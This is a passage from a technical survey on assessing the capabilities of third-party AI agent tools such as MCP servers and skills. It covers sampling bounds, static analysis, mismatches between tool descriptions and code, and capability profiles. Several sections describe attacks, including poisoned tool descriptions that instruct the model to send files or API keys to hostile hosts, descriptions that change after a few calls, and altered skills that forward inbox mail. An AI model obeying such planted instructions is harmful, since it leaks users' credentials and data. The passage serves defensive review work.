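By the same formula, a reviewer needs 299 clean runs to bring the bound below 1%. That would take about 16 minutes at SandScope's median of 3.2 seconds per scan. Making the runs independent is the hard part. If a tool always does the same thing with the same input, repeating one call 299 times provides only one observation.

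Pandey and colleagues used the same calculation for 140 listings drawn at random from the 5,971 that the scanner had judged benign. They read all 140 in full and found no threats. Since 0.05^(1/140) is about 0.979, the bound is 2.1%. Each trial is a listing rather than a run, and the trials are independent because the listings were drawn at random. Provided that a careful reader would recognise a threat, the result is compatible with up to about 126 missed threats among the 5,971 listings. It does not measure how often any one skill misbehaves when an agent runs it. Most of the skills ran only once, and a single clean run gives a bound of 95%.

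### The chance of meeting a new behaviour

The 3/*n* bound applies only to a behaviour that the reviewer named in advance, but a tool may also do something that nobody thought to look for. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it to software testing by treating each test input as an animal and the program's behaviour on that input as its species.

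The estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of calls. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 varied calls to a file-reading tool and sorts them by everything each call did:

| What the call did | Calls |
|---|---|
| Read the requested file | 62 |
| Returned an error without opening a file | 30 |
| Read the file and wrote a copy to a cache | 6 |
| Read the file and contacted an update server | 1 |
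| Started the program git | 1 |

Two behaviours each occurred only once in the 100 calls, so the estimated chance that the next call will show a new behaviour is 2/100, or 2%. The estimate treats the next call like one picked at random from the 100. Only two of those calls showed a behaviour that did not appear in the other 99.

Böhme's example is a test of an image-processing library with a fuzzer. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had each been followed by exactly one input. This gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would reveal a new behaviour. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. The library had not crashed. Since a crash would have counted as a new behaviour, the estimated chance that the next input would cause one is no higher than this.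 The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. Böhme argues that testing can at least show their absence with a probability that one can estimate.

The estimate is much less dependable with the few dozen calls a tool review might involve. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) shows that it errs slightly high on average, which is the safe direction. But in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of samples. A reviewer therefore cannot treat a single small-sample estimate as an upper bound.

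The estimate can also fall to zero far too early. If three calls all produce the same behaviour, no behaviour has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The earlier formula is more sensible here. If a named behaviour doesn't appear in three calls, that formula still allows it to occur in up to 63% of calls.

The answer also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the behaviours. Almost every call will look new if each file path counts as a separate behaviour, but almost none will if all file access counts as one. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) cites work by Kuznetsov and colleagues that found related estimators unreliable for a similar reason, as the results varied with the definition of the sampling unit.

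### When test calls do not resemble real use

Both calculations assume that the test calls resemble the calls the tool will receive in use. Böhme notes that claims based on a fuzzer's results hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If a scanner always sets `summary_only` to true, the Good–Turing estimate for `read_log` can approach zero even though the code that returns log lines has never run.

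Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly argue that the meaning of the estimate depends on where the observations come from. An estimate based on a fuzzer's observations describes randomly generated inputs, while one based on real users describes the share of users who will encounter something new. They prefer automatic reports from people using the software, which someone vetting a tool before adoption doesn't have. Tasks written by a reviewer or a language model may imitate real use reasonably well, but no formula can measure how well.

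Tests that adapt to earlier results create another difficulty, because later calls come from a different distribution than earlier ones. In one of Böhme's extrapolations, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it had adapted its inputs. Systems that revise a request after each failed attempt, like the one Sun and colleagues built, are good at finding behaviour because they adapt, but adapting also makes their results a poor random sample.

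The assumption fails when there is an adversary. Perhaps one ordinary call in a million would pass a tool the path of a credentials file, but an attacker who can influence the arguments will pass it every time. In most of Huang and colleagues' confirmed cases, a bare path was enough. A malicious tool may also behave differently when someone is testing it. The bounds therefore help estimate how often a benign tool will cause an accident in ordinary use, but they don't apply to deliberate misuse.

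### Static analysis as the opposite kind of error

A run can show much less than the code could do. In Pandey and colleagues' data, half of the listings could reach a shell, but the sandbox recorded only about one in twelve using one. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that a single session uses only a small part of a skill. Both figures are uncertain, for the reasons given earlier, so the true gap may be smaller than sixfold.

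Static analysis of program code can err in the opposite direction, by including actions the code could never perform. Let S be the set of actions that an analyser reports. The analysis is *sound* if S contains everything the code could do, so that O ⊆ P ⊆ S. The argument from absence is then valid, because an action missing from S is also missing from P. For example, if a sound analysis reports no network access, the code cannot access the network, which no number of runs without network access could prove.

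*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains the usual technique, abstract interpretation. The analyser works through the program using summaries of values instead of real ones. A filename that the user will supply later, for example, might be summarised as "any text". Where the program could take either of two branches, the analyser follows both and merges the results. If it meets code it cannot summarise, such as a function the program selects by name while running, it records that any effect is possible.

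Adam and colleagues apply static analysis to tools written in Rust and call the result a *synopsis*, a short list of the effects a tool can have and the arguments that influence them. They first label functions in the standard library, such as `std::fs::write` as "file write" and `std::net::TcpStream::write` as "network write". They label library functions rather than system calls because a program uses the same `write` call for a file, a network connection or a channel to another program. If a tool makes system calls directly, the analyser should either reject it or assign it a very broad effect.

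The analyser then starts at the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows the flow of data through all the code reachable from there. For `write_file`, it finds the file write directly and the network write indirectly, inside the metrics module. The resulting synopsis has three entries:

| Argument | Effect it can influence |
|---|---|
| `path` | File write |
| `content` | File write |
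| `content` | Network write |

The analysis doesn't require running the tool or guessing which arguments will trigger the metrics message, and it gives the same answer each time. It can also show that a tool has no outside effects. The same server's "workflow" tool, which produces a plan, is one example, so Adam and colleagues' system would allow it under any policy.

But the synopsis cannot distinguish a safe path from an unsafe one. A call to `write_file` might name `workspace/test/tests.py` or the shell's startup file, `~/.bashrc`. The same line of code performs both writes, and the agent supplies the path only when it makes the call. Since the analysis covers every possible call, "file write" has to mean a write to any path. So when the policy engine described earlier had only static analysis, it rejected legitimate writes along with harmful ones.

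Intent is just as hard to read from code. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a static scanner on 266 malicious skills they had made themselves. It missed all 11 that destroyed the user's files. Deleting a folder looks the same in code whether the folder holds temporary files or someone's work. This is less of a failure for a capability profile, because "can delete folders" is a correct entry in both cases. The reviewer still has to find out which folders the tool has reason to delete.

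### Where the static guarantee stops

An analysis is sound only for the code and effects it covers. Adam and colleagues chose Rust partly because its strict rules make effects easier to trace. They expect sound analysis of Python and JavaScript, in which many tool servers are written, to be much harder and to produce more false alarms. Their analyser also stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service, and has to make a broad assumption about what happens next.

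The list of effects can also be incomplete. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a soundness theorem for its skill analyser, but states that the guarantee covers only a catalogue of modelled behaviours, which is necessarily partial. Skills that assemble a web address or shell command while running may still need a test run.

Many scanners are not designed to be sound, so an empty result from them means little. For example, the static scores of 0 in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* came from an analyser that could not read JavaScript. A reviewer should therefore check whether an empty result means that the scanner found no such effect or that it could not analyse the tool's language.

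Prose instructions are a further problem, because the agent decides how to carry them out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares the commands written in 39 skills with the 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. About a third of the issued commands (50) belonged to a class that did not appear in the skill's own command examples. All 50 came from 14 of the skills, so the examples were a good guide for the other 25. The sample included only skills whose examples showed at least one specific capability, so the share cannot be generalized to all skills. Even so, the result shows that an assessment based only on reading a skill can underestimate what an agent will do with it.

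### How often the two methods agree

Pandey and colleagues applied both methods to the same listings, so their results show how well one can substitute for the other. In their static phase, a language model read each skill, supplemented by a few fixed checks. This was not a sound analysis. In the table, a listing counts as a risk under a method if that method produced at least one finding about exposure, and as a threat if the method gave it a threat score of at least 0.50.

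| Flagged by | Risk | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 | 11 |
| Static reading only | 1,653 | 292 |
| Execution only | 708 | 33 |
| Either method | 3,339 | 336 |

The two methods agreed on 29% of the listings that either one flagged as a risk. Static reading flagged 2,631 listings, execution flagged 1,686, and 978 were flagged by both. If the two methods had flagged listings independently, they would have shared about 700, so the actual overlap is only about 40% higher than chance would produce.

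The two methods largely detected different things, so their weak agreement isn't alarming. Static reading found unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while execution found them in one. A dependency is easy to see in a file, but a single session may never load it. Static reading also found far more listings whose instructions extended the agent's authority beyond the task (776 versus 182). But execution more often found a compromise spreading beyond the component where it began (730 versus 526), which is easier to recognise when it happens.

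The number of risky listings that both methods missed remains unknown. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, but this requires both rounds to sample the same population independently. The two methods here detect different kinds of risk, so the same calculation, which would give about 4,500 risky listings with some 1,200 missed by both methods, is not valid.

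The 708 listings flagged only by execution should be treated with some caution, because most skills ran without a control and the agent itself may have caused the flagged behaviour. The threat results are weaker still, because execution reported only three kinds of threat and the researchers already knew that two of them produced false alarms. For a reviewer, a clean result from one method is a poor reason to skip the other.

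### Remote servers

A reviewer usually can't make full use of either method on a remote server, because the code is on the operator's machine, where the reviewer can't analyse it, contain it or watch its system calls. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counts 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry, of which 3,007 (16%) offered a remote address but no downloadable package or link to source code. Another count in the same study found 1,210 servers that required a secret, such as an API key, before a user could configure a connection.

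Even a correct analysis of published source code may not describe the server in production. *Exposed by Design* points out that the server may run a different version, sit behind additional software, or have settings that the operator changed.

Calls to the server can produce some positive evidence. Canaries placed in the arguments or in a disposable account may reappear in replies. If a tool accepts a web address, the reviewer can supply one on a machine they control and see whether the server contacts that machine. Response times are weaker evidence. In one *Exposed by Design* test, a server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request that pointed it at an internal address, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds. The study treats this as evidence that the server tried to reach the address, though a slow reply can have other causes.

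Clean replies from a remote server are especially weak evidence. The operator could store every argument, pass it to another company or use it for some other purpose, and the replies would look the same. A reviewer can, however, list the arguments the server receives and the permissions attached to any account token. A cautious reviewer assumes that the operator can keep or forward all of those arguments and do anything the token allows. The granted set G is therefore the most informative part of a remote server's profile.

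Even a good test may soon be out of date. Of 464 servers that the scans for *Exposed by Design* confirmed were live on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Some may only have been temporarily offline, but the figure suggests that many deployments are short-lived. Servers that stay online can change without notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, notes that the registry doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions that applications depend on. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* checks for changes only within a session, by comparing two tool lists taken about 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, so a match is weak evidence that the tools will be the same a week later.

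Adam and colleagues suggest a way to make static evidence usable for remote servers. The developer would analyse the code and send the synopsis to the application when it connects. The server would also use remote attestation, in which trusted hardware certifies which program is running, to show that it matches the analysed code. The user could then rely on the synopsis without seeing proprietary source code. This requires the operator to cooperate and the user to trust the hardware. The researchers say a full system would need attestation, and their prototype consists of the analyser, a sandbox library and a modified application.

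## When declaration and behaviour disagree

A tool's description, its code and the record of its test runs can contradict one another. A contradiction is useful to a reviewer but doesn't show by itself which piece of evidence is at fault. The author may have described the tool badly, an analyser may have misread the code, or a run may have been too short to reach the relevant code.

### Kinds of mismatch

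Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition of a mismatch between description and code. (They are not the group that built SpellSmith.) They treat the tool's name and schema as part of its description, because the model sees those too. They separate a tool's functionality, Φ, from its effects on its surroundings, Ψ, and call the tool inconsistent when

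Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

where ⊈ means "does not lie within". Functionality has to match in both directions, so a tool that does less than its author claims is inconsistent. Effects count only when they go beyond the description. If an author warns that a tool may write to a cache and it never does, there is no inconsistency.

The researchers divide functional mismatches into four subtypes and undeclared effects into three. They found these examples in real servers:

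| Subtype | What the author declared | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Submits an order to a currency exchange after the user confirms | Submits the order without asking |
| Undeclared function | Echoes a message | Echoes the message and adds a secret key from the environment |
| Misclaimed function | Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | "Process some data" | Puts a number and a name into a fixed sentence |
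| Undeclared resource use | Returns the text of a document | Also saves intermediate files, which pile up over repeated calls |
| Undeclared change of state | Saves generated code to a file | Also makes the file executable |
| Undeclared data flow | Converts a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

Some of these tools belong in more than one row. The echo tool, for example, has an undeclared function and also leaks data. None of the subtypes fits a tool that omits one claimed function and adds an unclaimed one, although the formula covers this case.

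Overclaiming is often the least worrying kind of mismatch for a capability profile, because the tool can do less than the reviewer expected, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. The order tool, for example, has no confirmation step, and another tool in the study is described as running database queries "safely" but executes whatever it receives and commits the changes.

A tool whose code matches its description can still be unsafe. Huang and colleagues point out that a description can say a tool stages local files without specifying which folders are allowed. A Git tool with such a description could stage a credentials file from outside the repository without contradicting it. Comparing the description with the code cannot find this flaw, because the folder restriction is missing from both.

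### Drift and deception

By design, the definition covers accidental mismatches as well as intentional ones. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or leave out a default that seemed too obvious to mention. Such mismatches arise easily with MCP's Python software kit because it can use the comment at the top of a function as the tool's description, and programmers tend to write those comments for other programmers. When there is no comment, the model gets no description, which was true of 2,170 of the 19,200 tools that Shi and colleagues extracted.

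A tool's author can also deliberately write a false description to make the tool look safer or more capable than it is. This differs from tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. A poisoned description may still match what the code does.

The mismatch alone is rarely enough to tell which of these happened. The echo tool's secret key could be a theft attempt or a leftover from debugging, and the code would be the same. Some indirect evidence suggests that carelessness is the usual cause. About 8% of the servers studied (183) accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. On servers with several such tools, about two thirds of those tools shared their server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that the tools on one server share templates and documentation habits, which would spread the same mistake.

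Registry records show how often published information changes, but not whether it was ever right. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change left the identifiers the same. Some of these changes were presumably corrections. But 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name, and a user who had already installed one would not be notified. The move could be a routine change of hosting company or the work of someone who has taken over the project.

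Over shorter periods, descriptions are fairly stable. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the official registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of description texts changed within 30 days. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes to registry entries. However, an unchanged description can become inaccurate if the code changes, and neither study tracked the code alongside the text.

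### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker to look for these mismatches in Python servers. Their example is a tool whose description mentions only the weather, but which also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

DCIChecker finds where the server registers the tool, then collects its name, schema, description and main function. It follows calls from that function into the project's other functions, up to three levels deep. For the weather tool, this should reach the code that saves the city and sends the analytics event. DCIChecker also lists sensitive calls, such as network requests and reads of environment variables, with their arguments where it can work them out. It keeps a fixed web address but substitutes a placeholder for a value computed at runtime.

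A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the collected code twice, first to judge whether they are consistent and then to judge whether they are inconsistent. The wording matters because models tend to lean towards the answer that a question suggests. A model checking for consistency might pass the weather tool because it does return the weather. Prompting it to look for inconsistency makes it more likely to flag the saved city, but also to flag something trivial.

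If both answers have the same label, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to give the model both explanations and have it decide whether the alleged mismatch is real and significant. It also does this when both answers report an inconsistency but give different subtypes.

DCIChecker compares the declared set D with a model's reading of the possible set P, without running any tools. The model's input excludes the code of external libraries and any project code more than three calls away. The depth limit is probably a minor problem, since only 4.7% of the calls at the limit led to more of the project's own code.

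### Accuracy and prevalence

To measure DCIChecker's accuracy, Shi and colleagues took 200 tools it had labelled consistent and 200 it had labelled inconsistent, and two authors checked each one. They found eight false alarms and five misses.

| Method | Precision (share of alarms that were real) | Recall (share of real mismatches found) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only about consistency | 95.9% | 47.2% |
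| Asking only about inconsistency | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both questions, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Asking both questions brings a large gain, and 38% of the sample needed arbitration. However, the recall of 97.5% is too high for the collection as a whole, because half the sample came from tools that DCIChecker had flagged, while it flagged only about one in nine tools in the full collection. Among the 200 sampled tools that appeared consistent, there were five misses, a rate of 2.5%. At that rate, there would be about 378 misses among all 15,123 tools that DCIChecker passed, compared with roughly 1,831 correct alarms, so recall over the whole collection would be about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, anything from about 68% to 94% is plausible.

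The same sampling inflates DCIChecker's lead over other detectors. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 confirmed mismatches and the next-best detector found 90, but those 192 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them.

The main survey covered 2,214 Python servers with 19,200 tools. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the tools, which is 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Given the miss and false-alarm rates above, the true share among tools with descriptions is probably nearer 13%.

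Most of the flagged tools do not have undeclared capabilities. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of flagged tools, and the four kinds of functional mismatch together made up 75.2%. The remaining 24.8%, about 470 tools, had an undeclared side effect as their main problem. The number with some undeclared capability is higher, because it also includes tools with undeclared functions and tools with an undeclared side effect as a secondary problem.

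An earlier survey gave a lower figure for servers, but it looked for functions that an author had concealed and so ignored overclaiming by design. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and manifests, and found that about 13% had a match below 80%. The documentation for one server, `zerops-mcp`, described read-only access to GitHub, but the code contained a function that changes user information. Another, `longport-mcp`, gave access to a brokerage service, but its documentation didn't mention that it could place and cancel orders.

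These are useful leads, but a function missing from a README may still appear in the tool list that the model reads. Li and colleagues also started from every function that no other function in the project calls, which can include code that an agent can't reach. Their 13% and DCIChecker's 35% therefore shouldn't be read as a trend or as two estimates of the same quantity.

### Declared and observed egress

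SandScope compares declarations with behaviour instead of code. Tan and colleagues did this for egress, meaning outbound network communication, including blocked attempts. They counted a repository as declaring egress if at least one of its tools had a label for a capability that may involve outside services. They counted egress as observed if the run produced a connection attempt or some other sign of an outbound request. The 33 repositories that completed the deeper test divided as follows:

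| | Egress observed | No egress observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress declared | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Egress not declared | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Tan and colleagues regard the five repositories with both a network label and an observed connection as confirmed by the run. The confirmation is loose because they compare whole repositories, so one tool may have the label while another makes the connection.

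The 14 declared-only repositories, discussed earlier, are more likely to be cases where the run didn't exercise the capability than false declarations.

Reviewers should look most closely at the four repositories with observed egress and no matching label. The author may have left network access out of the description, as seems to have happened with the desktop configuration tool that tried to reach a browser-support host. Or SandScope may have failed to recognise how the server registers its tools, or assigned the wrong labels. If the connection came from a bundled library that the author never thought about, it would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

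For the last ten, neither method produced evidence of egress.

If declarations were a good guide to what a run would show, egress should have turned up more often where authors had declared it. In fact it turned up in 5 of 19 such repositories (26%) and in 4 of the other 14 (29%). Cohen's kappa expresses the same result as one number, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two methods agreed on 15 of 33 repositories, or 45.5%. Given the row and column totals, chance alone would give 46.6%, so

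kappa = (0.455 − 0.466) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ −0.02

In this test, declarations did not predict observations, but 33 repositories are far too few to show that declarations are worthless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 26% and 29% runs from about 33 percentage points in one direction to 29 in the other, so there could still be a strong relationship either way.

The test was also shallow. SandScope made cautious calls with generated arguments and skipped tools it judged likely to have side effects, many of which would probably have contacted an outside service. The distribution across the four cells changed when Tan and colleagues moved from their first brief scan to these deeper calls, so it depends partly on how thoroughly the tools are tested.

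Kappa is a harsh measure here too, because it counts every declared but unexercised capability as a disagreement. If all nine repositories with observed egress had declared it, no author would have understated anything, but kappa would still reach only 0.43 because ten other repositories declared egress without showing it.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* found a similar shortfall between declaration and behaviour in a much larger comparison. It identified 5,666 of 12,230 tools as potentially risky from their descriptions and schemas. An agent then called those tools by name, and the study confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 of them, or about 19%. Confirmation required more than a working tool. For network access, for instance, the agent had to send planted or otherwise sensitive data through it. The study ran only the flagged tools, so it has no equivalent of SandScope's observed-only cell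 and can't show how often a tool with a harmless-looking description has greater reach.

### What skill authors pre-approve

A skill's `allowed-tools` list looks more like a formal declaration, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers use it. Pandey and colleagues compared those 770 lists with the capabilities that a language model had inferred from each skill's files. The comparison covered only the five capability classes that both sources can express, so it left out credentials and environment variables.

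| Result of the comparison | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the inferred capabilities | 166 | 22% |
| List only understates them | 300 | 39% |
| List only overstates them | 147 | 19% |
| List understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |

Of the lists, 457 (59%) understate at least one capability, 304 (39%) overstate at least one, and 157 do both. They most often omit shell execution and network access. The most common overstatement is file reading, perhaps because it is easy to name.

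Skills on ClawHub had declarations more often than skills on skillsmp, but those declarations were less accurate. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills with readable headers had a declared list, and 88% of those lists understated the skill's capabilities. On skillsmp, the figures were 9.9% and 31%.

It is slightly unfair to say that some of these lists "understate" what a skill uses, because the field only pre-approves tools and its specification doesn't ask authors to list them all. An author who leaves out the shell because users should approve each command has filled in the field correctly. The omission misleads only a reviewer who treats the list as a full inventory. Overstating is more directly harmful because it removes confirmation prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

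The sandbox runs give limited support to the result. Among the skills with lists, 91 used at least one comparable capability during a run, and 54 of those used one that the author hadn't listed. As with the other sandbox results, the executing agent may have caused some of this unlisted use.

### Why Android apps erred the other way

Research on phone apps had led people to expect the opposite error, in which developers request more permissions than they need. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built Stowaway, a program that finds the system functions an Android app calls, works out which permissions those calls need, and compares them with the permissions the app requests. According to Pandey and colleagues, studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills all found that developers mostly request too much.

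Android enforces permissions, so an app that reads contacts without requesting access fails, and its developer soon notices and corrects the omission. An unnecessary request causes no failure, so excess requests build up. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists several reasons why the excess persists, including poor documentation, outdated permissions that nobody removes, and the effort of checking each one. Some developers also request all the network-related permissions together when the app needs only one.

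Because the `allowed-tools` field restricts nothing, an author who omits the shell from it gets no error message and has little reason to complete the list. An Android permission request helps determine the granted set G, but a skill's list puts no upper limit on G.

The Android research also shows that a mismatch can come from an error in measurement. Tools like Stowaway depend on a map from system functions to permissions, and a gap in the map makes a necessary permission look unnecessary. *NatiDroid* (2021) tested two such maps and found that each had wrongly marked permissions as excessive in about 71% of the third-party apps examined. With skills, the reverse error can occur. If the language model infers a network capability that a skill doesn't have, an accurate list of capabilities will look incomplete. Before blaming an author for a mismatch, a reviewer should therefore find the line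 of code or log entry that supports the reported behaviour.

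## Using a profile to decide whether to adopt a tool

If a profile keeps the supporting line of code or log entry next to each capability, a second person can check the review and decide what to do about the tool.

### A specimen profile

The sample profile below describes `write_file`, the file-writing tool to which Adam and colleagues added undisclosed usage metrics. The code and the static result come from their work, but the version number and the two test calls are hypothetical. In the first call, the network is blocked and the reviewer saves a new file, `notes.txt`, in the workspace. In the second, the reviewer saves the same file in a fresh copy of the workspace, and a stand-in server accepts the metrics message.

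| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | `write_file`, on a local MCP server written in Rust |
| Version | 1.4.0, with digests of the program file and the tool definition |
| Declaration | "Writes `content` to file at `path`" |
| Code analysed | All the server's Rust code reachable from the tool |
| Test calls | Two, with the same arguments, in a Linux container |
| Access without a sandbox | The user's own files and network, and any environment variables passed to the server |
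| Next review | When either digest changes, or after six months |

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different digest. The second part of the profile lists the capabilities.

| Capability | Evidence | Scope | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | Declared, possible and observed | Any path, according to the description and code; only `notes.txt` in the calls | Paths outside the workspace |
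| Replace an existing file | Possible, but not mentioned in the description | Any file the user can change | Calls that name an existing file |
| Send usage metrics | Undeclared, possible and observed (blocked in the first call, completed in the second) | The tool's name and the size of the content | Whether a setting changes the message or its destination |
| Read files or environment variables | Undeclared, not found in the code, not observed | None known | Anything outside the analysed Rust code |
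| Return text to the model | Observed | A short confirmation, without the file's content | Error messages |

The second call shows that the stand-in server receives only a name and a byte count, which the static analysis could not determine. The last column records that the reviewer never tested whether the tool can write outside the workspace. Without that column, a reader might think it cannot.

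Pandey and colleagues sketch a similar profile for an imaginary skill that uploads reports. In it, they also suggest that the reviewer next check how sensitive the report is, what the skill's API token permits, and whether the destination is authorised. For `write_file`, the equivalent question is who operates the metrics server.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a related document, a manifest for a filesystem server, signed by its publisher. It lists the server's version, its operations, the scope of each permission and an expiry date. The manifest is still a declaration because the publisher writes it, but an expiry date is useful in a reviewer's profile too.

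For most users, this profile supports restricting the tool. The application can let the server write only inside the workspace and block its network access. In the first call, the tool still saved the file when the metrics message failed. A developer working on an open-source project in a disposable virtual machine could reasonably accept the tool as it is, since neither the metrics nor a misdirected write would do much damage there.

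A company might investigate further if another tool on the same server needs the network, because blocking all network access would break that tool. If the company cannot confine the server and would use it on confidential code, it should refuse the file-writing tool, since many other tools can write files.

### Combinations matter more than counts

Counting capabilities is a poor way to decide which profiles to examine first. A tool that can read, write, rename and delete files in one folder has four capabilities but no way to send data anywhere. A tool that can read an API token and contact outside hosts has only two, but it could leak the token.

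Pandey and colleagues' collection contains 4,431 skills with an elevated capability, far too many to read by hand. Reviewers could feasibly read the 397 (6%) with both credential access and outbound network access, or the 628 (10%) that combine private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. In the second combination, an attacker can use the untrusted content to steer the agent and the outbound channel to extract the private data. The researchers suggest that marketplaces use these combinations to select skills for human review before publication.

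Such combinations are weaker evidence of malice. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 58 both harvested credentials and sent data to an outside server. The odds of sending data out were 2.24 times as high for skills that harvested credentials as for the others (*p* = 0.020). Liu and colleagues state that this result survives correction for multiple tests, but they count 91 pairs of patterns, for which the usual correction would require *p* to be below about 0.0005. The comparison also cannot show how often harmless skills do both, because all 157 skills were malicious.

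Harmless MCP servers probably have a similar pair of capabilities very often. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to list the capabilities of 296 popular servers. The lists included outgoing network access for 83.1% of the servers and reading of environment variables for 79.6%, so at least 62.7% had both. Many of these servers may only be logging in to an online service, so a reviewer can't conclude much from the combination unless the profile names the variable and the host.

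An automated reviewer made this mistake with a skill called `research-lookup`. *The Devil Wears Markdown* reports that the reviewer labelled the skill malware partly because it read an API key and sent it to an outside server, but that server belonged to the service the key was for.

Dangerous combinations can also span several tools. *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of every tool it has loaded. A reviewer should therefore compare a new profile with those of the tools already installed.

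Restricting each tool's access can keep one tool from leaking what another reads. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes software documentation using one server for files and another for web pages. An attacker adds an instruction to a tool description, directing the model to send each file's contents to a hostile site. If the user has limited the second server to the documentation site, the request fails even if the model follows the instruction.

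### The case for review by profile

The argument for reviewing tools this way has three premises:

1. The profile covers the access through which the tool could do serious harm.
2. The version that the agent runs is the version that the reviewer profiled.
3. A reviewer with the profile makes better decisions than one without it.

If all three are true, profiling should reduce the harm from third-party tools. Each is open to objection.

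### Harm within permitted access

Some attacks use only capabilities that a tool legitimately needs. Pan and colleagues found two examples among the attacks that got past their permission system, SkillGuard. One altered an email skill's instructions to make the agent forward every message in the inbox to another address, which needs the same permissions as ordinary sending. The other altered instructions to make the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only permission to read and write that document. An accurate profile would list every capability these attacks used, and none would look out of place.

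Bühler and colleagues found the same limit when they ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers in containers that enforced a list of permissions. By their count, the containers stopped nine of the attacks, one only in some of its forms. An attack on a server's database succeeded because the server could not work without the database. Another succeeded through instructions in a tool description for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server's tool.

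Defenders of profiling can answer that the profile still shows how much damage such attacks could do. Someone who knows that a skill can send email can give it an account without confidential messages, or require approval for each email it sends. More precise entries would also help. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the domains a skill may contact, which would stop the skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server but not from misusing the email service it is meant to use. The first premise therefore holds reasonably well for what a tool can reach, but not for what someone does with that access.

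Gaps in the list of capabilities seem to be a smaller problem. Two of the SkillGuard researchers read 1,260 skills and marked each resource that the instructions told an agent to use. Of the 1,408 resources they marked, 1,407 fitted a type already on their list. But the test covers only explicitly mentioned resources, and 476 of the skills mentioned none.

### Keeping the profile tied to the version

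*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a remote server that adds a `delete_repository` tool in an update. Almost all applications enable new tools as they appear, so the agent gains the tool without the user's knowledge or approval.

Existing tools can change too. In an attack that Bühler and colleagues tested, a weather tool has a harmless description until the agent has called it three times. The server then replaces the description with instructions to read a configuration file and retrieve API keys. A reviewer who made only two calls would have profiled the harmless version.

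To detect both kinds of change, the application should check the digests of the program file and its dependencies before launching a local server, and the digests of the tool definitions every time any server sends them. If a digest no longer matches, the application can suspend the affected tools until someone profiles them again.

A digest covers only the files it was computed from, so it misses any code that a server downloads at startup. The AgentBound container has a related weakness. It installs the server's package from a public registry at launch, before its network restrictions take effect, so unless the user pins the version, the container may apply an old list of permissions to new code.

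A signature on the profile would show who made it and which version it describes. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor sign profiles, but they have not built a system to do so. They also note that a signed profile can still be incomplete. For a remote server, the user can check the digest of the tool definitions, but can check the code behind them only if the operator supports attestation. The user can therefore establish the second premise for a local server with fixed dependencies, but must mostly take it on trust for a remote one.

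### Whether reviewers decide better

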